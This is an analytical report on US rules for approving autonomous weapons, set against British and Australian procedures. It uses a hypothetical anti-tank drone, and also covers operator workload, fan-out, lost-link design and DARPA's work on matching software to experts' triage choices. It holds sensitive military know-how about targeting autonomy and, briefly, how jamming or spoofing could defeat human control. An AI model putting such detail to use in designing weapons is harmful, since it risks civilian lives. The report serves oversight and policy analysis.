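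At each stage the three officials must verify seven things, which the table groups by what they protect.

| What the conditions protect | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Trials have shown that they can; training and doctrine explain the weapon's autonomy and its limits; trained operators understand the controls |
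| Limits on the attack, and people and objects that are not targets | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else breaks off or asks; its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate condition |
| Safety from failure and interference | The design minimises failures; plans exist for realistic tests | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for new problems; tests are complete, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
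| Law and ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles; lawyers have done a preliminary review | Use will follow the AI principles; lawyers have completed their review |

The gap in the last column is odd. Elsewhere the directive requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will stay within its limits, and the legal review should consider civilians. But an official who worked only from the fielding list could approve a drone without asking specifically how it had performed around bystanders in its trials.

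None of the conditions includes a number. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, the officials have to decide for themselves how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

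### The example system before development

If the army wanted the drone with both modes, it would submit its planned screens and launch procedures to meet the condition on human judgement. For mode A, these should show that the operator gets a clear enough picture, for long enough, to decide about a single vehicle. In mode B the operator selects no targets, so the evidence has to show what the commander will know about the area at launch and what limits the commander can set.

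Engineers would then have to show how the drone keeps to those limits. Enemy jamming of satellite navigation can leave the drone unable to detect that it has left its four square kilometres. Mode B needs a rule for this, such as ending the search when the drone's position estimate becomes too uncertain. In mode A, the risky period is between the operator's selection and the impact. If the chosen vehicle goes behind a barn and a different one comes out, the drone must break off the attack or return to the operator for a new decision.

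The condition on non-targets requires two lists. One contains everything the recognition software might mistake for an armoured vehicle in the places where the army expects to fight. The other contains everything that should stop an attack but that the software cannot recognise, such as medics collecting a wounded crew. In mode B, the army should be able to name a precaution for each entry, such as a shorter flight, an area without farms or a live link. In mode A, the operator may catch many of these cases, but only if they are visible in the picture the drone sends.

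The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The army's analysis of failures would therefore have to cover both an operator in mode A who selects the wrong vehicle and a drone in mode B that attacks a painted wooden tank. The test plan should be proportionate to the harm an unintended engagement could do, which suggests many more trials with civilian vehicles for mode B.

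The department's AI principles require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In both modes, traceability requires records of where the training images came from. Governability is harder to achieve because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. In mode A, an operator can do this while the link holds. In mode B with no link, the drone would have to detect its own misbehaviour, but a drone that has mistaken a harvester for a tank would have no indication of the error. The directive's definitions allow weapons that nobody can recall, so the officials would have to decide whether an automatic cut-off is enough.

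Lawyers complete the file with a preliminary review of the weapon in each mode.

### The example system before fielding

By the second approval the army needs results instead of plans.

| Condition | Evidence for mode A | Evidence for mode B |
|---|---|---|
| People exercise judgement and care | Operators reject wrong vehicles at the pace of a real mission | Commanders set sensible limits for unfamiliar areas, and refuse some launches |
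| Safeguards and monitoring | Attempts to hijack the link fail; the unit logs what operators select | Attempts to mislead the navigation and camera fail; the unit can recover records of flights without a link |
| Tests and reprogramming | Error rates for drone and operator together; engineers fix a fault quickly | Error rates for the drone alone, among decoys and civilian vehicles; engineers fix a fault quickly |
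| Training and doctrine | Operators know when the software's labels are unreliable | Commanders know what the software cannot recognise |
| Understandable controls | The operator can always see which vehicle is selected | The operator can see that the drone is selecting, and how to stop it if there is a link |
| AI principles | An investigator can trace a wrong label to its cause | The same, and a means to disengage a drone that misbehaves |
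| Legal review | Lawyers approve the weapon as operators will use it | Lawyers also approve the kinds of place and mission |

Putting both modes in one product adds the danger that the operator will confuse them. An operator who believes the drone is in mode A will wait to be prompted for a target, when the drone is actually in mode B and has already selected one. The condition on controls requires clear feedback on the system's status, so the trials should include operators who are tired, busy and switching between modes.

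Monitoring matters more for mode B because fewer people see what the drone does. Suppose the enemy starts parking tanks beside hospitals a month after approval. Operators in mode A would probably notice within a day. A unit flying mode B without a link would find out only from flight records or the damage.

### Changes that need a new review

A modified weapon must go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so substantially that the original review no longer covers them. Adding mode B to a drone that had only mode A also requires both approvals, because this turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

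Adding supply lorries to the example system's targets would almost certainly require a new review, as would moving it from open plains to a city. Retraining the software on better photographs of the same tanks probably would not. It is less clear whether engineers would need a new review to replace the whole recognition model with one that scores better in tests. The targets and the mission would be the same, but the new model may make different mistakes, which nobody has yet examined. The directive does not define "substantially", so the need for a review depends largely on who first decides whether a change is minor.

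Before fielding, the army must prove that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This condition is in some tension with the rule that a large enough correction restarts the approval process. Smaller corrections need only new tests, which must confirm that critical safety features still work, so a unit under fire has a strong reason to describe each change as small.

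### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the US Department of Defense intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the directive's senior-level review.

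The Pentagon's law-of-war manual sets three main questions for the legal review of a weapon: whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that a specific rule bans. Lawyers answer these questions for the weapon's normal, expected use. Under the Red Cross's commentary on Article 36, states are likewise not expected to foresee every possible misuse.

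A rifle passes legal review easily because the soldier decides whom to shoot, and the law on choosing targets applies to the soldier. Much the same is true of mode A. In mode B the drone selects the targets, so lawyers have to consider whether it can distinguish lawful targets in the places where commanders will send it. They need test results to judge this because they cannot tell from a neural network's code. This is one reason why the review before development can only be preliminary.

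Lawyers can settle many questions before an anti-tank drone is fielded. They can confirm that no treaty bans its warhead and that it can direct its attacks at armoured vehicles on open ground. They can also approve it on conditions, such as a ban on flights over towns and a fifteen-minute limit on each flight. Attacks on tanks predictably wound their crews, so a competent review should also address the medics who may come to treat them.

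Approval before fielding cannot settle whether a particular attack is proportionate. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both depend on the circumstances at the time. Destroying a tank that is about to overrun a position may justify a risk to civilians that destroying the same tank in a repair yard would not. Someone therefore has to judge proportionality for each launch.

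The quality of the review also depends on the state that conducts it. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a regular review procedure, and governments rarely publish the results.

### British and Australian procedures

In Britain, the defence ministry's JSP 936, a November 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, from office software to weapons. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks and manage them throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this work. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review separately.

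JSP 936 would therefore cover the headquarters program that ranks 300 vehicles, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But JSP 936 relies heavily on a risk rating given by people who work for the organisation that wants the program. If the team behind the program describes it as a filing tool, it may get a light review. The American procedure covers fewer systems, but it sends mode B to three officials outside the service requesting it, however modestly that service describes the drone.

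In a 2019 paper to the UN expert group, Australia described what it calls a system of control. The controls begin with law and policy, continue through design, testing, legal review and training, and include the orders for a particular operation and the review after it. Australia presented these as the ordinary controls on any weapon, said they can also govern autonomous weapons, and did not propose a special approval for autonomy.

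For mode B, an advantage of the Australian approach is that it treats the orders for each flight and the drone's design as parts of the same system. A commander might have approval to use the drone in general but have orders not to fly it near a particular village. But no step in the Australian approach requires a senior official to decide whether letting the drone select its own targets is acceptable, which is the purpose of the American review.

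### Objections to the directive

Critics object that the word "appropriate" is undefined, while American officials defend it as flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes one fixed minimum: someone has to weigh the conditions and choose to launch. Above that minimum, the three signatories decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

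Leaving reviewers to decide what "appropriate" means would be easier to accept if outsiders could see some of their decisions. In January 2023 the Department of Defense presented the new directive as a sign of its commitment to being "a transparent global leader". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that by October, department officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review. Courts publish their judgments, so later cases can narrow the meaning of vague words like "reasonable". The reviews can't narrow the meaning of "appropriate" in the same way while they stay secret.

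A law passed for the 2025 fiscal year requires yearly reports to Congress until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, Congress expanded the reports to cover legal reviews.

The waiver has also drawn criticism. Any of the four officials who sign approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency. In wartime almost any weapon that works is urgently needed, so waivers could become routine.

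The waiver removes only the two approvals and the lists of conditions attached to them. The directive's separate requirements for testing, training and legal review remain. However, the army would lose a second opinion, because the people who want mode B would also judge whether its tests were good enough.

Congress now requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration. This should discourage casual waivers, but a drone could fly many missions before the notice is due. The rule also applies to any successor directive, though if a successor abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

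Decision aids are the largest gap, and the Pentagon's best reply is that other rules apply to them. The White House's June 2026 memorandum requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI across the national security agencies. It also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard methods within 120 days. These requirements would formally cover the headquarters program. But the memorandum has no list of conditions like the directive's fourteen, and nobody comparable to the three signatories has to approve a targeting program. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, whose accompanying framework had required risk assessments for high-impact uses of AI.

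Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The headquarters program fits that description. Guidelines would be weaker than an approval process, but they would at least require someone to write down how staff should use the list of 20.

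### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 directive appears to remain in force unchanged, since the White House's memorandum did not suspend it while the Pentagon works on the overdue update. By law, the secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may not be public.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the 90-day timetable. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and to the deaths of civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego argued that an enemy who understood this would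 have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Even an official who cares only about military advantage therefore has a reason to keep the tests against spoofing.

The organisations around the directive are also changing. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but the planners wrote that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

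The reported plan does not change who approves an autonomous weapon. But the command is supposed to get "service-like authorities", and the planners are discussing with Congress powers to acquire weapons. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review, but not the new command. If the command starts to develop its own drones, the Pentagon will have to add it to the directive, or a service will have to submit the drones on its behalf. A command that both builds drones and sends them into battle would also be under pressure to approve its own work, which makes approval by officials outside the command more useful.

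A memo that Hegseth signed on 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. The memo states that "protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Components must still send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, now through the task force's legal adviser.

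Many of these weapons never needed senior approval, because the exemption for local defence covers operator-supervised guns that protect a base from incoming drones. The memo affects the ordinary approvals below that level. An official who refuses a request because the gun might hit a passing light aircraft will be listed in the same log as one who lost the paperwork. A hurried official could also overlook the exemption's limits. A weapon that flies out from the base to find and attack the people launching the drones would need the full review, because it is not intercepting an attack and its targets are not limited to materiel.

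Congress may change the rules before the Pentagon does. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review into law. The draft would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The example system could meet these requirements in mode A, but it would probably fail the supervision requirement in mode B with no link, which today's directive allows. A House committee's version left more of this to the Pentagon.

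The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The same year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Requiring realistic tests would have little effect if there were not enough staff to observe them.

Negotiators for the two chambers have since agreed on a compromise bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The Senate committee's rules can take effect this year only if they are in that text, Congress passes it and the president signs it. Until then, the 2023 directive requires a programme manager with a drone like the example system to take it to the three officials.

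## Dividing the work between operator and machine

A weapon's engineers divide the tasks between operator and machine before the three officials see it. Much of the promised human judgement depends on that division. If the example system sends its operator 40 vehicles an hour in mode A, and each needs three minutes of thought, the operator would need two hours to consider the vehicles sent in one hour.

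### Levels of automation

Designers often describe the division of work with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) merges some of the levels to compare experiments on drones. The table applies this merged scale to the example system.

| Level | What the computer does | In the example system |
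|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator searches raw video for vehicles |
| 2 | Offers every option | The drone marks every vehicle in view |
| 3 | Offers a selection | The drone marks only likely armour |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the operator approves | The drone proposes one vehicle and waits |
| 6 | Suggests one option and carries it out unless the operator objects in time | The drone announces an attack and starts a countdown |
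| 7–10 | Decides and acts alone | The drone attacks, and may or may not report it |

Mode A could sit anywhere from level 2 to level 5, and mode B starts at level 6.

A single rating for a whole weapon hides how much of each function is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In both modes, the example system does nearly all the gathering and analysis and steers itself to the target; the modes differ only in who chooses the action. But the operator in mode A chooses from what the software has already analysed, so heavy automation of the analysis can leave little to choose. The headquarters program that cuts 300 vehicles to 20 narrows the choice in this way, although the scale would not count any of its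 decisions as an attack.

The levels describe a design but do not predict how well people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A designer can use the scale to record what the operator and the machine each do, but still has to watch people use the design.

### Approval, a veto or limits set in advance

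Designers can make a drone wait for the operator's approval before each attack, or let it attack unless the operator vetoes it. They can also have the commander set limits before launch and leave the individual attacks to the drone. When there are more targets than the operator can review, a drone that needs approval holds off on the unreviewed ones, and some escape, while a drone subject only to a veto attacks those targets anyway. With limits set in advance, the operator has nothing to review during the flight, so the outcome depends largely on how well the commander foresaw what would happen.

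The 2003 Iraq war showed the danger of giving operators only a veto. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted that they had too little training. Even so, a veto may be the most human control that air defence allows. It makes much less sense for the example system, since letting a tank escape for ten minutes is usually a smaller loss than killing a bus full of people.

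Experiments have not settled whether it is better for operators to approve each action or to hold a veto. Ruff and colleagues found that people controlling up to four simulated drones performed better and understood the situation better when they approved each action than when they had a veto. But Cummings and Mitchell found in 2006 that a veto could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out drones' tasks. Operators may also approve actions without thinking about them. In trials by Dunlap, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and under the higher levels of automation they killed more things that were not targets. This tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants is called automation bias.

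Limits on area, time and target type suit a drone that will probably lose its link. Suppose that ambulances and other vehicles whose presence should stop an attack enter the search area at random, two an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 86% during an hour's flight and 39% during a fifteen-minute flight. A smaller area should lower the average. A limit on target type doesn't reduce the number of arrivals, but it makes the drone less likely to attack an ambulance by mistake. It doesn't protect an ambulance parked beside a tank that the drone attacks.

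These arrangements can be combined. A sensible order for the example system might limit it to four square kilometres and fifteen minutes, and also require approval of each attack while the link is working.

### How many recommendations one person can review

Suppose a proper review takes three minutes, in which the operator looks at the picture, checks what else is nearby, compares the location with a map of protected sites and decides. Even without pausing, one operator can then review at most 20 recommendations an hour.

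A load of 18 an hour looks manageable, but recommendations don't arrive at neat intervals. Several may come together while the operator is busy with a difficult one, and the time lost in quiet spells never comes back. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average:

time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (review rate − arrival rate)

If an operator can review 20 recommendations an hour and 18 arrive, a recommendation takes half an hour on average, with 27 minutes of waiting and three of review. In that time, a vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel 15 kilometres. About one recommendation in seven would take more than an hour.

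| Recommendations an hour | Share of the operator's time | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 10 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The row for 14 an hour is probably the highest a planner should accept. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The formula leaves out this effect and counts the ninth review in a row as being as good as the first.

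The formula also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that recommendations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly around an average of three minutes, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one person takes the recommendations in order and never drops any, and that the shift lasts long enough for the queue to settle. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average delay at 18 recommendations an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 16.5. Delays would also be shorter for the first several hours of a shift that began with no recommendations waiting. On a battlefield, however, delays can easily be longer than the formula predicts, because a single column produces a burst of recommendations. The figure of 30 minutes therefore matters less than how sharply the delay rises as the operator's spare time disappears.

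A commander who finds the delay too long has a few choices:

- Add a second reviewer who shares the same queue. The average drops to just under four minutes, at the price of another trained person.
- Send fewer recommendations. At 12 an hour the average is seven and a half minutes, but the software has then rejected the other six with nobody looking at them.
- Shorten the reviews. Cutting each one to two and a half minutes brings the average down to ten.

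Shortening reviews is the most tempting option, because giving up thirty seconds of thought saves twenty minutes of delay. A tired crew may well shorten its reviews without being ordered to. A ministry that approved the weapon on the basis of three-minute reviews should therefore record how long they actually take.

Changing the order of the queue can also help. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when a scheduler chose which one the person attended to next than when the person took them in order of arrival. For targets, taking the quick cases first would leave the difficult ones until last, when the information about them is oldest. Letting recommendations expire would be safer, so that a vehicle nobody has reviewed after ten minutes leaves the list until a sensor finds it again.

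### How many drones one person can supervise

Armies also want one person to run several drones. The usual estimate of how many is called fan-out. It uses two quantities, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, helped to develop. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula:

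fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can search on its own for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the operator can deal with three other drones during those nine minutes, for a total of four. With a fifth, at least one drone would always be overdue.

The formula assumes identical drones doing independent jobs. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Accepting a lower standard of performance lengthens the neglect time and so allows more drones. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, though it makes the robot no better at reaching its goal. Armed drones raise a further difficulty because a drone in mode B can search perfectly well until it picks the wrong vehicle, whereas a search robot's performance may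 decline gradually.

Drones also spend time waiting for a person, and Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to interaction time in the formula. With three minutes of waiting in the example above, fan-out falls from 4 to 2.5, so the operator can manage two drones.

An experiment measured how long drones waited for their operators. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions with either 7 or 13 events that required a new plan. Groups of three used different aids, ranging from a plain table of times to a program that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while an operator worked on their problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed anything. Including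 these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one operator could supervise by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was 36% even with the program that fired automatically.

More help did not always improve performance. One aid highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Under a heavy load, its users concentrated so hard on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is weak evidence, but inattention was the largest source of delay under both light and heavy loads.

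Cummings and colleagues compared eight earlier simulations, in which the most drones that one person controlled effectively ranged from 1 to 12. Operators who approved the machine's decisions and had some help with navigation managed four or five. The highest figures, 8 and 12, were for munitions that navigated entirely by themselves on one-way flights. The operators of the 12, which were Tomahawk missiles, still approved decisions about the mission, so approval alone does not seem to limit an operator to four or five. These comparisons are rough, because the reviewers estimated the levels of automation afterwards and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

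Recent work suggests that the standard formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both predicted more robots than people could handle, and the new model's prediction was closer to the actual number. An operator who checks a drone every three minutes when it could safely fly for nine will manage two drones instead of four. An operator who makes the opposite mistake may take on more drones but leave each one unattended for too long.

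In the scheduling simulations, by contrast, the largest possible team was always at least as big as fan-out. The two results are compatible because the simulations show what a good schedule permits, while Perkins and colleagues measured what people did.

An operator can control a much larger team by giving orders to groups, but sees less of each machine and has less power to direct it. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments that included this arrangement. The larger team may be worth that loss if the swarm only takes photographs. If the swarm is armed, group orders don't reduce the time needed to review each target. When fifty drones find fifty vehicles in ten minutes, reviewing them at three minutes each takes two and a half hours.

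### Maven and the cell of 2,000

The best-known figure for how much software can reduce staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq.

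Software could plausibly save military staff a lot of time. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project behind Maven, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Software that puts these sources on one map removes a great deal of clerical work without necessarily removing any human judgement.

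But the comparison covers only output and staff, not how many targets were wrong. It comes from exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy fire and no displaced civilians entering the area. The staff figures may not be comparable either, since the 20 are the members of a cell and the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported one. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the software. Soldiers who saw an algorithm perform worse in changing weather could take the problem to its developers, who are not counted among the 20.

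The claim has also changed as people repeat it. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's hundredfold difference is in the number of staff. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour or quality of judgement, but its figures concern speed and staffing.

According to Probasco, army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At three minutes per decision, this would take 50 reviewers working without a break, or just over 70 at the safer rate of 14 decisions an hour each. A cell of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision if its members did nothing else. Many dismissals could take less time than that, but a decision to attack a vehicle in a village should take at least that long.

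Faster targeting software makes human review harder. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and large language models with a further fivefold increase. If most of that speed goes into finding targets, the same reviewers face a growing backlog of recommendations.

### What the operator has to see

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a target that the software has detected and compares the weapons available by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike in the same system and watch the result. Staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this. The weapons comparison is useful to someone who has already decided to attack, but deciding whether to attack requires different information.

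In the example system, the screen should show the original picture and the time the camera took it, as well as the software's label. At 18 recommendations an hour, the average picture is half an hour old when the operator decides, so the drone should supply a new one before any attack. The operator also needs a view wide enough to show what is beside the vehicle, and a reminder of what the software cannot recognise, because a 94% confidence score for "armoured vehicle" does not indicate whether medics are present.

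The operator also has to know which mode the drone is in, which vehicle it is tracking, how much time is left to intervene and what it will do if nobody responds. Someone supervising several drones needs to see which one has been waiting longest, because the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's study lost a lot of time when nobody noticed them. But a display can draw so much attention to one problem that the operator neglects the rest, as their scheduling aid showed.

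Even with a good screen, the operator needs something to do besides watch it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, advises giving users an active part in the work, because people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it. In mode A, the operator might have to say what is near the vehicle before the approve button works. This takes a few seconds, which the time budget should include. Keeping the operator active is harder in mode B, where they may watch for forty minutes and then have ten seconds to object.

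### When contact is lost

Jamming, hills and damage can cut a drone's radio link, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the drone will do without it. Olsen and Goodrich compare delay on a link to neglect by the operator. By this comparison, a drone should stay armed and out of contact no longer than it could safely go unattended.

In mode A, a drone that loses its link before the operator has selected a target may keep searching and recording, but it must not attack, because choosing its own target would put it in mode B. If the operator has already selected a vehicle, the drone may finish the attack only if the selection is recent and it can still tell that vehicle from the others. Otherwise it should break off the attack.

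If the link has a delay of five seconds in each direction, the operator sees a vehicle where it was five seconds ago, and the command reaches the drone five seconds later. At 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle has moved more than 80 metres by then. The operator therefore has to select a vehicle that the drone is tracking, not a point in the picture.

If the operator has a veto, the drone should treat a lost link as a veto. Otherwise, anyone could remove the operator's veto by jamming the link. The drone should also not switch from mode A to mode B when the link fails, because jamming or terrain could then determine whether a person selects the targets. A commander who wants the drone to keep fighting without a link should choose mode B at launch and set its limits accordingly.

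This caution has a military disadvantage. If every jammed drone abandons its mission, a cheap jammer is an excellent defence against expensive drones. A jammed drone can instead move to a safer place and circle there, trying to reconnect for as long as its fuel allows. Before launch, the commander should choose where it will land or crash, with its warhead made safe, if it can't reconnect. If the link returns, the operator should review what the drone recorded during the gap and approve any attack again, because the information behind the earlier approval may no longer be true.

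## Matching the machine's choices to trusted people

A commander's limits on area, time and target type cannot settle every decision a machine may face after losing its link. Some decisions depend on priorities that people rarely write down, such as how much risk to accept or whom to help first. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, has tried to copy those priorities from people through its In the Moment programme. The programme measures how trusted experts make hard choices, steers software towards similar choices, and tests whether people would let the software decide. The published experiments concern decisions made by medics rather than decisions about using weapons.

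### Decisions without an answer key

Engineers usually test recognition software against an answer key. People label thousands of photographs as tanks or lorries, and the software's error rate is the share it gets wrong. This works because people agree on the labels. They agree much less about triage, which is deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough help for everyone. A medic may have to choose between one soldier with severe wounds and three with moderate ones. Two experienced surgeons can choose differently without either having misread the injuries.

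DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's call for proposals, describes its subject as decisions with no right answer, on which trusted people frequently disagree. Without right answers, there is no error rate to measure, so an official needs some other reason to trust a machine. DARPA proposed basing that trust on the machine's resemblance to people whom the armed forces already trust with such decisions.

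The idea comes from medical imaging. Experts who outline the same feature on a scan draw slightly different boundaries, and according to Military Embedded Systems, an algorithm counts as comparable to a human if its boundary falls within the spread of theirs. But those experts are all trying to find the real edge of an organ, and there may be no equivalent right answer for surgeons to find when they set priorities.

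The call gave two examples of military uses for the software. Soldiers with little medical training could rely on software modelled on a group of experts. In a field hospital, software could copy the colonel who runs the hospital and answers for its decisions. In both cases the software would decide without anyone approving each choice. A year later, in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), programme manager Matt Turek said he also expected semi-automated versions that people could override.

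### From scenarios to a score

Researchers first write forced-choice scenarios, called probes. Each probe should reveal something about a decision-maker attribute, a measurable tendency in how a person chooses when experts disagree. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe two attributes from the work of SoarTech, a DARPA contractor. A medic high in "volume of life" tries to save as many people as possible, even if this means passing over the worst injured. A medic high in "quality of life" favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

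A pool of trusted experts then answers the probes, each working alone. DARPA expected only three to five experts and did not require them to agree. The distribution of their answers shows how common each tendency is in the group. The software answers the same probes, and an alignment score measures how closely its tendencies match theirs. In the first phase, the software had to match the largest cluster of experts, and in the second, it had to match a single person.

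DARPA wanted a score from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match) but left the formula to its contractors. Cohn and colleagues base theirs on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the machine's and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Cohn and colleagues do not say how the divergence is turned into a score, but the simplest way is to subtract it from 1.

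The table illustrates this simple version with invented numbers. In it, a surgeon and two machines each answer ten probes on each attribute.

| | Surgeon | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to save the most lives | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Chose the patient likely to function best | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Score, volume of life | | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Score, quality of life | | 0.60 | 0.93 |
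| Average score | | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Machine A weighs numbers roughly as the surgeon does but reverses the surgeon's view on quality of life, which lowers its average. Machine B scores 0.93, even though its choices could be random. A high score therefore means little until someone compares it with the score of a machine that has no profile.

This formula also compares proportions, not individual probes. A third machine could choose to save the most lives in eight probes out of ten, as the surgeon did, but make its two exceptions on different probes. It would score a perfect 1 on that attribute while agreeing with the surgeon on only six. DARPA's call is for software that shows the same attributes in the same contexts, but this calculation alone would not detect a failure to do so.

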